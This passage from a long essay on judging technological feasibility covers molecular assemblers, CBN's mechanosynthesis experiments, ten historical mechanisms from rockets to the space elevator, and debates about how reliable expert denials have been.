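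The most direct tests of Drexler's proposal come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. It has filed patents on the work. Its main advance is to invert the STM, putting the sharp tips on the surface below and a flat silicon crystal at the end of the probe. The usual tip ends in an unknown arrangement of atoms, which makes reactions hard to repeat. CBN's tips are identical molecules, each with three legs, a rigid cage and, at the top, a pair of carbon atoms capped by an iodine atom.

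To cause a reaction, the team raises the voltage until the iodine comes off, which leaves the carbon reactive. It lines the molecule up with a chosen site on the probe, sets the voltage to zero and brings the two together, going 0.05 nm deeper on each attempt until something changes. It then uses a fresh molecule to image the site.

Barrera and colleagues used this method to remove single hydrogen atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues added carbon pairs at sites they had prepared by removing two hydrogen atoms, then lengthened the pairs into four-carbon chains (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). Blue, Morin and colleagues worked on bare silicon (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026).

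| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
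| Leave a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned molecule | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

The last two rows come close to testing the sticky fingers problem. When the probe, which ends in bare silicon, pulls back from the molecule, the carbon pair either comes off the molecule and stays on the silicon, or stays bonded to the molecule and may pull out a silicon atom. In the first molecule, a germanium atom holds the carbon pair almost exactly as strongly as the silicon does, and the pair stayed behind only 54 percent of the time. Blue and colleagues then made a molecule with shorter legs and with carbon in place of the germanium, which bonds to the pair more strongly. It removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials. Smalley was right that fingers can stick, but chemists can choose how strongly they stick, and a strong bond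 is useful for removing atoms.

None of this is close to an assembler. The largest carbon pattern has nine pairs of atoms, and the team made it at 4 K in a near-perfect vacuum. At that temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 N/m would jitter by only 0.002 nm, so these experiments avoid most of the thermal motion that a machine would face at room temperature. Blue and colleagues removed silicon at 77 K, but that is still about −196 °C.

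The error rates are also far too high. Multiplying the success rates for the four steps from prepared silicon to two finished chains gives about 70 percent. At 93 percent a step, a product that needed 100 steps would come out perfect about once in 1,400 attempts. For an even chance of a perfect product after a million steps, each step could fail at most about once in 1.4 million tries. A builder who notices and repairs mistakes can tolerate a higher error rate. Blue and colleagues have started to do this by picking up a stray silicon atom, though they had to inspect an image to find it.

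Posch calls the carbon work another step towards assemblers, but not yet the leap to them. Automation may help with the slow inspection. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

Several teams have used mechanical force to make and break chosen bonds, so mechanosynthesis is now known to be physically feasible. The molecular assembler remains an open case. Drexler's proposal depended on a machine that builds complex products, and nobody has built one or shown that it cannot exist.

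### Why there is no assembler yet

In 1986 Drexler predicted that assemblers would exist within 30 years, or by 2016, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) on the blog Bayesian Investor. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle suggested 2015 to 2019. They had noticed that the first automatic replicating robot came 45 years after the first hand-operated replicating blocks, so they added 45 years to the dates of 1970s experiments in which biologists assembled a living amoeba from parts of others. Because those experiments had nothing to do with mechanosynthesis, this method was closer to numerology than to forecasting.

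Advocates were sometimes less definite. *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter on the Foresight Institute's site, calls the timetable unpredictable and lists ten, fifty or a hundred years as possibilities for the technology.

Smalley would explain the delay by saying that assemblers cannot work. The recent experiments count against his claim that the sticky fingers problem is fundamental, but less against his claim about a short list. CBN has shown that it can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, add carbon pairs and lengthen a carbon chain, all on one kind of surface. That list is still short, and it does not yet include building a solid block of any material.

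A second explanation is that physics permits an assembler but nobody has found a way to build the first one. The changes of plan support this. Feynman wanted to shrink machines. Drexler began with proteins, then in 2003 proposed using self-assembly, perhaps with help from microscope probes, to make simple machines that would build better ones. The Foresight Institute's working papers for a technology roadmap (2007) cover mechanosynthesis, DNA, proteins, ceramics and several ways of growing crystals layer by layer. If the route were known, the field would probably not have needed so many candidates. CBN's method appeared in print 44 years after Drexler's first paper, and it depends on specially designed molecules and a new kind of probe, which the calculations in *Nanosystems* could not have supplied.

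Advocates tend to blame slow progress on a lack of money. Freitas and Merkle wrote that the schedule depended far more on budgets than on technical difficulty, and Drexler said the "dangerous illusion" that molecular manufacturing was infeasible had held back American work. There is some support for this view. The New Atlantis reported that politicians who funded nanotechnology thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing, while an industry spokesman who dismissed Drexler's ideas as fantasies had much more modest aims.

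Bayesian Investor thinks that few institutions had a reason to pay for developing molecular assemblers. Investors might have waited perhaps 10 to 20 years without capturing the profits, and universities showed little interest. The blog's author once believed that fear of a rival would have driven development, but now doubts that the United States could still run anything like the Manhattan Project.

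It is hard to tell whether a lack of money or the lack of a known route held assemblers back, because finding a route takes money. But the comparison with the Manhattan Project leaves out that governments paid for the bomb after physicists had discovered fission and counted the neutrons it releases. Drexler had no comparable result to show a sponsor in 1986 or in 2003. CBN now has a few, funded by the Canadian government and a company that prints banknotes. The same money might not have produced them in the 1990s, since CBN's Ottawa team also relied on decades of other people's work with scanning microscopes.

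## Less famous cases that worked, failed or remain open

Flight, the chain reaction, fusion power and the assembler cannot give a base rate, since four cases are too few and people remember them partly because of how they turned out. Ten less famous mechanisms make a larger sample, though not a random one. The table gives the number of years from the first reasonably complete description of each mechanism to the result that settled whether it would work.

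| Mechanism | Described | Settled | Years | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket to orbit | 1903 | 1957 | 54 | Realized in practice |
| Laser | 1958 | 1960 | 2 | Realized in practice |
| Field-effect transistor | 1925 | 1960 | 35 | Realized in practice |
| Cloning of an adult mammal | 1938 | 1996 | 58 | Realized in practice |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | 1942 | 1946 | 4 | Ruled out |
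| Net power from muon-catalysed fusion | 1947 | 1980s | About 40 | Ruled out with present muon sources |
| Energy from hafnium, triggered by X-rays | 1999 | 2001 | 2 | Ruled out at the claimed rate |
| Interstellar ramjet | 1960 | 1978 | 18 | Ruled out as first described |
| Fault-tolerant quantum computer | 1980s | – | Over 40 so far | Shown physically but not yet practical |
| Space elevator | 1960 | – | 66 so far | Open |

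### Rockets, lasers, transistors and a sheep

Tsiolkovsky's equation of 1903 gives the speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

**v = c × ln(M / m)**

Here c is the speed of the exhaust, M the rocket's mass at launch and m its mass when the fuel has run out. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Kerosene and liquid oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 3.2 km/s, so M/m has to be about 19. Everything except fuel can make up only 5 percent of the launch mass. If the tanks and engines alone make up 10 percent, the rocket cannot reach orbit even with no cargo.

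A rocket can get round this by dropping its empty tanks. If two stages each supply half the speed, M/m is only 4.3 for each, and about 2 percent of the launch mass can be cargo. Robert Goddard patented a multi-stage rocket in the United States in 1914, and Tsiolkovsky analysed "rocket trains" in 1929. Nobody yet knew whether engineers could build a combustion chamber that would not melt, pumps that could feed it, or a system to steer the rocket. German engineers had solved much of this with the V-2 by 1944. On 4 October 1957 a Soviet multi-stage rocket put Sputnik into orbit, and within eight years a company was selling telephone links by satellite.

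The laser depends on a process that Albert Einstein described in 1917. Light of the right wavelength can make an atom that holds extra energy release it as more light, with the same wavelength and direction. Normally this adds little, because far more atoms are ready to absorb light than to release it. Charles Townes and his students at Columbia University reversed that balance for microwaves in 1954. In 1958 Townes and Arthur Schawlow proposed doing the same for visible light, using mirrors to send it back and forth through the material. The laser is another threshold mechanism, because the light grows if each round trip adds more than it loses.

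It was unclear which material would work. Ruby looked unpromising because one measurement suggested that it turned only about 1 percent of the light it absorbed into a red glow. Theodore Maiman, at Hughes Research Laboratories in California, measured it again and found about 75 percent. In May 1960 he put a ruby rod inside a photographic flash lamp and produced the first laser light. The year 1958 is a fairer starting point for the prediction than Einstein's work 43 years before the laser, because Einstein described a process in atoms and proposed no device.

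In October 1925 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent application for an amplifier that needed no vacuum tube. A voltage on a metal plate would draw electrons into a thin film of semiconductor, or push them out, and so control the current through the film. Nearly all transistors now work this way. William Shockley of Bell Labs tried a similar device in 1945 and saw no effect. His colleague John Bardeen explained a year later that the semiconductor's surface was trapping the electrons.

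Electron traps at the silicon surface were a serious problem. By a rough calculation, a field of a million volts per centimetre across a layer of silicon dioxide draws about 2 trillion electrons to each square centimetre of the silicon below. The same area has almost 700 trillion surface atoms, many of them with an unattached bond. If one atom in 300 traps an electron, none of the extra electrons is free to carry current.

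Lilienfeld had the mechanism of the field-effect transistor right in 1925, but nobody then knew that the semiconductor's surface would be the obstacle. Research on this problem led Bardeen and Walter Brattain to a different kind of transistor in 1947. Mohamed Atalla's group at Bell Labs later found that growing an oxide layer on hot silicon ties up most of the loose bonds at the surface. Atalla and Dawon Kahng presented a working field-effect transistor in 1960.

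The German embryologist Hans Spemann suggested in 1938 putting the nucleus of a specialized cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. If the egg developed into a normal animal, the specialized cell must have kept a complete and usable set of genes. Robert Briggs and Thomas King did this with cells from early frog embryos in 1952, and John Gurdon later raised frogs from the gut cells of tadpoles. Mammals were harder, and in 1984, after many failures with mice, James McGrath and Davor Solter concluded that cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer was "biologically impossible".

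McGrath and Solter had put nuclei into fertilized mouse eggs. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland used unfertilized sheep eggs. They first starved the donor cells to stop them dividing, which synchronized the cell cycles of the nucleus and the egg. Dolly, born in July 1996, came from an udder cell of a six-year-old ewe and was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Companies now sell clones of horses, cattle and pets.

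### Ignition of the atmosphere

There are some mechanisms that everybody hopes will fail. In July 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build nuclear weapons. Teller, Bethe and Emil Konopinski were there, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Around that time, Teller's calculations suggested that a fission bomb might start runaway fusion in the air, as Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can release 17.7 million electronvolts when they react. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for it to react too, the reaction would spread around the world.

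In a Los Alamos report of August 1946, LA-602, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the case against a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere. The report came a year after the first bomb test, but physicists had worked through similar arguments before the test. The report compares the rate at which the reactions would add heat with the rate at which fast electrons would radiate it away. As in a fusion reactor, both rates grow with the square of the density, so the comparison depends only on temperature.

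At the same temperature and with the same number of nuclei, nitrogen radiates about 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 times as much energy as hydrogen, because its nucleus has seven times the charge and comes with seven electrons. Nobody had measured how easily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the calculation assumed the extreme case, in which they react every time they touch. Even then, more energy was lost to radiation than gained from reactions at every temperature. The margin was narrowest just above 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion °C, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains.

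No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The particles from each reaction travel tens of metres before they lose their energy, so they would escape from a small fireball without heating it. The paper's example is a sphere of air 57 metres in radius. Heating it to 10 million electronvolts would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, and the Hiroshima bomb fissioned less than a kilogram. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the paper's conclusion that such temperatures would need bombs much bigger than any then under consideration. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which widens the margin further.

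In LA-602, Konopinski and his colleagues made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, to show that a nuclear reaction in the air would die out anyway. This is the reverse of Drexler's exploratory engineering. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* says their analysis "fairly definitively refuted" the possibility. Konopinski's group allowed that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and asked for further work because they had little experimental data. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore resolved most of that uncertainty. They found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium could sustain one, if a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off.

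Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the wartime project, reportedly said in a later interview that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The source of this figure is unclear, since LA-602 compares heat gained with heat lost and contains no such probability. The physics excludes ignition of the atmosphere more firmly than Compton's remark suggests. The many hydrogen bomb tests since then are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody would have survived an ignition to record it.

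### Muons, hafnium and the ramjet

Muon-catalysed fusion works, but it uses more energy than it releases. A muon is a short-lived particle like an electron but 207 times heavier. When it takes an electron's place in a molecule of heavy hydrogen, it pulls the two nuclei about 200 times closer together, and they fuse even in cold hydrogen. The muon usually comes free and can trigger another fusion. Charles Frank, in Britain, described the process in 1947, and a year later Andrei Sakharov, in the Soviet Union, saw it as a possible source of energy. In 1956 Luis Alvarez's group in Berkeley discovered it by accident in photographs of particle tracks.

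The unknown was how many fusions one muon could cause. Experiments in the 1980s reached about 150 in a mixture of deuterium and tritium. At 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) each, this gives

150 × 17.6 MeV ≈ 2,600 MeV,

while making a muon takes about 5,000 MeV. A power station that turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity would need about 700 fusions per muon just to replace the energy it used.

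A muon lives for only two millionths of a second, and after about one fusion in 200 it also stays stuck to the new helium nucleus and can't catalyse anything else. Even a muon that never decayed would therefore average only about 200 fusions, releasing about 3,500 MeV. This rules out net power from the process as Sakharov and Alvarez imagined it, at least with current muon sources. That conclusion is less firm than the one about the atmosphere, because someone may find a way to make muons with less energy or to knock them loose from the helium. Acceleron Fusion, an American company, raised money in 2024 to try both.

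The hafnium case began with a reported result that others could not repeat. Hafnium-178 has a long-lived excited state, or *isomer*, in which each nucleus stores 2.4 MeV. A gram of the isomer stores as much energy as 300 kilograms of TNT, but takes 31 years to release half of that energy. In 1999 Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas and his colleagues reported that X-rays from a dental machine made the nuclei decay about 4 percent faster. They thought an X-ray lifted the nucleus to a slightly higher state, from which it could drop to its lowest state at once. Such a trigger might have led to a new kind of bomb or power source, and the US Defense Department paid for research.

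In 2001 a team from Argonne, Los Alamos and Livermore exposed hafnium to a far more intense X-ray beam and saw no effect, though they would have detected one thousands of times smaller than Collins had claimed. This firmly excludes the reported effect, but not every way of triggering an isomer. Physicists have triggered one in tantalum-180, although each photon has to carry more than ten times the energy stored in the nucleus. A trigger that releases more energy than it uses may exist in some nucleus, but there is currently no good reason to expect one.

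In 1960 the American physicist Robert Bussard proposed a starship that would scoop up hydrogen between the stars with a magnetic field, fuse it in a reactor, and use the exhaust to push itself forward. Because the ship would carry no fuel, the rocket equation would not limit its speed. But space near the Sun has roughly one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need a scoop 5,000 kilometres wide to collect one kilogram a second.

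Drag is a worse problem than size. Fusing hydrogen into helium converts about 0.7 percent of its mass into energy. If the ship brings the gas to rest inside its reactor and puts all of this energy into the exhaust, the exhaust leaves at

√(2 × 0.0071) ≈ 0.12

of the speed of light. Above that speed, stopping the gas slows the ship more than the exhaust speeds it up. Bussard's ship could only go faster if it recovered almost all the energy of the incoming gas. Ordinary hydrogen also fuses extremely slowly, and a typical proton in the Sun's core waits billions of years. In 1978 Thomas Heppenheimer calculated that a reactor burning it would radiate about a billion times more power than it produced.

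This rules out the ramjet Bussard described. In 1975 Daniel Whitmire suggested using carbon as a catalyst to speed up fusion, and nobody has shown that every version of that idea must fail. But researchers in the 1980s found that the magnetic scoop would produce more drag than thrust, and proposed using it as a brake.

### Quantum computers and the error threshold

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, physical systems such as single atoms that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A program makes the paths to wrong answers cancel and the paths to right answers reinforce each other. Richard Feynman argued in the early 1980s that such a machine could simulate molecules and materials that ordinary computers can't, and David Deutsch described a general-purpose version in 1985.

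Noise was the obvious reason to doubt that quantum computers could work. Heat or a stray field can alter a qubit by any amount, and measuring the qubit to check for errors destroys its information. Peter Shor found a way round this in 1995. A *logical qubit* spreads its information over many physical qubits, and the machine measures only how these compare with one another. *Scalable logical qubits* (Troyer, Nayak and Martinis, 2026) explains that these comparisons turn continuous noise into discrete errors that a computer can identify and correct.

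The comparisons need more qubits and operations, though, and those bring errors of their own. The *threshold theorem*, which several groups proved in the late 1990s, gives the condition under which correction wins. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, state the relationship as

**p_L ∝ (p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)**

where p is the chance that a physical component fails, p_th is the threshold and p_L is the chance that the logical qubit fails. The *code distance*, d, measures how much redundancy the code has, and a code of distance 7 can correct any three errors. Raising d by two multiplies p_L by p/p_th. If the components fail half as often as the threshold allows, each step halves the logical error rate. If they fail twice as often, each step doubles it, and a bigger code only makes things worse.

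Lavasani and colleagues, at the company Quantinuum, tested this on Helios, a processor that uses barium ions as qubits. They stored a logical qubit through 20 rounds of error correction and counted how often it came out wrong.

| Code distance | Physical qubits | Logical errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 5 |

On average, each step reduced the error rate about twelvefold. The second reduction looks smaller than the first, but this may be chance, because the figure for distance 7 rests on only three failures in 29,000 runs. Google's superconducting processor had earlier cut its error rate by a factor of 2.14 per step, reaching about 1,430 errors per million rounds at distance 7, according to *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026).

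The size of the reduction strongly affects how many physical qubits a useful machine needs. Troyer and colleagues estimate that the simplest useful applications need over 100 logical qubits with error rates of about one in 10 billion. If each step keeps giving the same reduction, Helios's ions would reach that rate at distance 17, with about 430 physical qubits for each logical one, while Google's processor would need distance 51 and about 5,200. The most demanding applications need over 1,000 logical qubits and an error rate of one in a million billion. With ions, that would take distance 25 and roughly 940,000 physical qubits, not counting those that prepare special states for the harder operations. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, quoted on the Quantinuum result in Rojas (2026), *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, also expects a useful machine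 to need fewer than a million. But ions are much slower than superconducting circuits, so an ion machine might take far longer to finish a calculation even though it needs fewer qubits.

The Helios experiments were also limited to memory and Clifford gates, a set of operations that an ordinary computer can simulate easily. The team worked out the corrections after each run, but a real program needs them while it is running. Other groups have demonstrated the missing parts. Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing*, a plan for the US Department of Energy, date the first complete fault-tolerant computations to 2024 and 2025 and call them tiny. They add that experimenters have now demonstrated every key component of a large machine.

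A larger calculation, run by IBM and the University of Chicago on 70 logical qubits, attracted more attention in late 2026. The circuit had 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 of the harder operations that can't be built from Clifford gates. The team used error detection, which means discarding runs with a detected error, and not error correction, as Rojas claims. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) gives a lower bound of 0.349 for the fidelity of the result, where 1 would be perfect. This was impressive for a circuit that ordinary computers cannot practically simulate, but the method can't scale to a large computer because, as Troyer and colleagues point out, the share of runs without an error shrinks exponentially as programs get longer.

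The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued for twenty years that quantum computers of this kind are impossible. The threshold theorem assumes that errors are mostly independent, and Kalai doubts this. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (Kalai 2026) gives an example in which two qubits become entangled (linked so that neither has a state of its own) by way of a third. In the example, each of the two operations has a 0.5 percent chance of wiping both the qubits it acts on. In the standard model, the two entangled qubits are wiped together only if both operations fail, which happens 0.0025 percent of the time. Kalai conjectures that the real rate is close to 0.5 percent. Large groups of entangled qubits would then sometimes fail all at once, which no code could correct.

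Kalai says the conjecture is still open, and the Helios team did not measure the joint errors it predicts. But he also expects the obstacles to appear in small devices, which now looks doubtful. Errors too large for the distance-7 code occurred only three times in about 600,000 rounds, and the team saw no significant correlation between errors more than one round apart. A larger machine could still run into a limit that does not appear at 73 qubits.

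Fault-tolerant quantum computing appears to have been shown physically but is not yet practical. Bennink and colleagues want the Energy Department to have, by 2028, a machine with at least 100 logical qubits that can do 10,000 to 100,000 of the harder operations. By current estimates, outperforming the best ordinary supercomputers on useful scientific problems may take 1,000 logical qubits and billions of these operations.

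### The space elevator

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Yuri Artsutanov proposed hanging a cable from space down to the equator, which vehicles could climb into space without rockets. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator orbits once a day, so it stays above the same spot. If a cable extends from that height both down to the ground and further out, gravity pulls the lower part down and the Earth's rotation flings the upper part outwards. The two effects can balance, which keeps the cable taut.

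The difficulty is that the cable has to hold up its own weight. The tension is greatest at the satellite's height, so the cable should be thickest there and taper towards the ground. If the stress is the same all the way along, the cross-section at the thickest point divided by the cross-section at the ground is

**exp(4.84 × 10⁷ × density / strength)**

with density in kilograms per cubic metre and strength in pascals. The constant is the energy, in joules, needed to lift one kilogram from the ground to the satellite, less the help it gets from the Earth's rotation.

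| Material | Strength (billion pascals) | Density (kg/m³) | Thickest cross-section / thinnest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel wire | 3 | 7,850 | About 10⁵⁵ |
| Kevlar | 3.6 | 1,440 | 260 million |
| Strong carbon fibre | 7 | 1,790 | 240,000 |
| Small bundles of carbon nanotubes | 80 | 1,600 | 2.6 |

These figures leave no safety margin, and halving the stress to provide one would square each ratio. Steel would not work, and a carbon-fibre cable would be impractically heavy. Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon one atom thick, would be strong enough. A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing measured the 80 billion pascals in 2018, but on bundles only a few centimetres long. The longest single nanotubes are about half a metre long, and a longer fibre is more likely to contain a defect that weakens it.

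The space elevator is an open case. A suitable material exists in tiny amounts, but nobody knows how to make tens of thousands of kilometres of it with few enough defects. A strong enough cable would also have to survive lightning, space debris and its own swaying for years.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The existence of a natural example is a poor guide to which of these mechanisms worked. Nobody knew of a natural laser in 1958, but a laser worked two years later. Bussard's ramjet failed even though stars run on hydrogen fusion. An early demonstration is not a reliable sign either. Alvarez saw muons cause fusion in 1956, and the process still can't produce net power. Shockley's 1945 transistor showed no effect when tested, but later transistors worked on the same principle.

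Predicted mechanisms tended to work when their builders could change whatever stood in the way. For the field-effect transistor, Atalla could cover silicon's loose surface bonds with oxide, and for cloning, Wilmut and Campbell could choose a different egg and starve the donor cells. Nobody can change how often a muon sticks to helium, how slowly protons fuse or how strongly hot nitrogen radiates. Having alternatives also helped. Maiman could have tried another crystal for his laser if ruby had failed, but an interstellar ramjet has to burn the mostly hydrogen gas it finds in space.

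A Scientific American article from 1940 assured readers that uranium would not explode. It relied on a French experiment in which a chain reaction in uranium under water had died out. The result was correct for that arrangement, but physicists could use a different moderator or a purer isotope. In *Don't Worry*, Sandberg uses this case to argue that evidence against something under known conditions cannot simply be extended to other conditions. McGrath and Solter made this mistake in 1984 when they generalized from failures with fertilized mouse eggs to all mammals. Konopinski and his colleagues avoided it because the composition of the air was not going to change and they had assumed the worst case for everything they had not measured.

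People could have applied this test in advance in some cases. Physicists had known since the late 1930s how slowly protons fuse, so a reader of Bussard's paper could have seen the problem in 1960. J. D. Jackson pointed out the sticking of muons within months of Alvarez's discovery. In 1925, however, nobody knew what Lilienfeld's obstacle was, so nobody could have said whether it was fixed. A fixed quantity can also turn out to be favourable, as the number of neutrons per fission did. Hafnium does not fit the pattern. There were other isomers to try, and the claim failed because the original result was wrong.

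By the same test, quantum computing looks more like the successes, because engineers can reduce error rates and can use ions, neutral atoms or superconducting circuits. It would belong with the failures if Kalai is right that nature sets a minimum rate for errors that occur together. The space elevator is harder to classify, because people may learn to remove the defects in nanotubes but have almost no alternative material. The test doesn't show how long success will take. The obstacles to the laser and to cloning both turned out to be removable, but the laser took two years and cloning took 58.

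## How accurate past judgements of feasibility were

Judging whether a new technology can work, when it will exist and what it will change takes three separate skills. In 1901 Wilbur Wright believed that people would fly one day, but his guess that it would take fifty years was 48 years too long. Most collections of famous forecasts mix the three kinds of judgement, so a list of errors can make experts look bad at all three when they were bad at only one.

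### Eminent scientists who said no

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that when eminent scientists call a dangerous technology impossible or very distant, their denials are a reason to doubt it but not to "bet our lives against it", because their track record is too poor. His examples are Rutherford calling atomic energy "moonshine", Fermi calling a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and Wilbur Wright saying that powered flight was fifty years away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had used the same three examples in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He added that most people learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima, and that a reactor probably still seemed fifty years away to outsiders while Fermi's was running in Chicago.

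Michael Aird agreed with much of this conclusion but thought the evidence was weaker than it looked. In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), he takes the cases one at a time. Rutherford's speech provoked Szilard into looking for a way to release nuclear energy, so it was no coincidence that Szilard had the idea soon afterwards. Fermi put the chance at ten percent when Rabi pressed him, and events with a ten percent chance do happen one time in ten. Wright made his remark in private, repeated it publicly seven years later, and may only have been venting his frustration. Hiroshima came as a surprise largely because of wartime secrecy. Aird also checked the first and last quotations in an unsourced list of famous people who had supposedly called aeroplanes impossible. He confirmed the first, but for the last he found mainly inspirational web pages that gave no source.

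His more general objection is to how the examples were selected. Suppose experts have made 1,000 recorded judgements about new technologies. They would have made ten mistakes if they were right 99 percent of the time, and 990 if they were right 1 percent of the time. Someone looking for four embarrassing errors would find them in either case, so finding them hardly helps to tell a good record from a terrible one. Four wrong judgements would be strong evidence if they had been drawn at random, but these were not. Aird guesses that Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also uses the Fermi story, influenced one another. He adds that if writers keep returning to such murky examples, clearer ones may be hard to find.

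Several commenters defended Ord and Yudkowsky. One argued that Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to prompt the discovery, which makes technology look even less predictable. Another said that a listener who hears "remote" cannot tell ten percent from one in a million, so the public learns little from experts who talk this way, however good their private estimates are. The same commenter thought Fermi's ten percent estimate showed that he lacked most of the information he needed. Another argument was that even a biased sample sets a minimum if it comes from a small group. If history contains only 100 technologies as important as the aeroplane and the atomic bomb, those two show that at least 2 percent surprised almost everyone.

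The commenters are right about communication, but Fermi's estimate is still weak evidence of bad judgement. Suppose the things he called ten percent likely happened half the time. A single success would then be five times as probable as if his estimates were accurate. That would be moderately strong evidence against him if someone had picked the forecast without knowing the outcome, but people retell this one because the reaction worked.

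None of Ord's three cases is a clear, reasoned denial of feasibility. Wright misjudged a date, Fermi gave a probability, and historians disagree about how much Rutherford meant to rule out. A better example is McGrath and Solter's published conclusion, based on experiments, that simple nuclear transfer could not clone mammals, which was proved wrong within twelve years. It is still only one case, and it too comes to mind because it was wrong. Examples collected in this way show that such errors sometimes happen, which is enough for Ord's question of whether to take precautions, but no number of them can show how often the errors happen.

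### Should Fermi have gone above ten percent?

Yudkowsky thinks Fermi's number was too low even on the evidence of early 1939. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, he argues that known physics already suggested a chain reaction, so ruling one out would have required some new physical fact. The lack of a demonstration was weak evidence against one, because nobody would have produced a chain reaction by then even if it was possible. He suspects that Fermi was playing the solemn doubter and made the number up.

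Yudkowsky also describes a common way to underestimate a project's chances. A sceptic multiplies the probabilities of all the steps that have to go right but never lists the different ways the project could succeed. He advises taking the physics at face value. He applies this advice to Drexler's molecular machines too, which he expects to work because current physical models imply that they should.

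The problem with this argument is that the number of neutrons released per fission was itself an unknown physical fact in January 1939. If it had been slightly lower, natural uranium and graphite could not have sustained a chain reaction, and nothing known at the time ruled that out. The error rates of a working assembler are unknown in the same way.

Yudkowsky soon conceded part of this for a different reason. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), he accepts that every route to nuclear weapons may have depended on the Earth having enough uranium-235. Reactors make plutonium from uranium-238, but this takes neutrons, and in Chicago Pile-1 almost all of them came from the small share of uranium-235. If so, nuclear weapons came close to being impossible, and ten percent may have been a reasonable estimate, though he does not see why Fermi chose it over 2 or 50 percent.

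A rough calculation supports the concession. Uranium-235 decays by half about every 700 million years. If physicists had lived 700 million years later, it would have made up about 0.4 percent of natural uranium instead of 0.7 percent. The multiplication factor of even an infinite pile of uranium and graphite would then have been about 0.8, and they would have had to enrich the uranium before they could start any chain reaction. This shows that a chain reaction in natural uranium was only narrowly possible, but Fermi may not have had uranium-235 in mind when he answered Rabi.

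One commenter on the post considered how the number of elements Szilard could have tried affected his chance of success. If ten elements each had an independent ten percent chance of releasing enough neutrons, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. But the chances are not independent, because whether fission releases neutrons depends mostly on how heavy nuclei split in general. If one element fails, the others probably fail too. In the extreme case they all succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at ten percent.

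### Denials that were wrong for good reasons

In the same post, Yudkowsky asked readers for scientific denials that were wrong but justified. The case for impossibility had to be stronger given the knowledge of the time, and the technology had to arrive within about seventy years. The only other example he could think of was Kelvin's estimate that the Sun was around sixty million years old, which was wrong because of physics that nobody yet knew.

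The readers' best candidate was graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Theorists had good grounds for thinking that such a crystal would be unstable, but Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated it in 2004. Another reader objected that a free sheet does curl up, and that the pessimists had forgotten that it could rest on a backing. Other suggestions had little to do with technology. Astronomers once argued that the Earth stood still because they saw no shift in the stars' positions, but the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte denied that anyone could learn what stars are made of, about two decades before Anders Ångström's work on the light that elements emit and absorb.

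Fusion and the laser are better examples. In the 1960s, some physicists feared that every magnetic fusion device would lose heat too fast, and years of experiments supported this fear. People who doubted that ruby would make a laser relied on a published measurement that was wrong.

This short list is weak evidence that scientists who wrongly deny a technology have usually been careless, because foolish denials make better stories than careful ones. Careful denials that prove right are rarely retold. Few people remember who rejected hydrino theory, the claim that hydrogen can drop below its lowest known energy level. One commenter recommended looking through an old journal's archive to see how many amazing breakthroughs came to nothing. Someone who doubted every one of those breakthroughs would usually have been right, and would have been wrong about a few without reasoning badly.

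### Grading the enthusiasts

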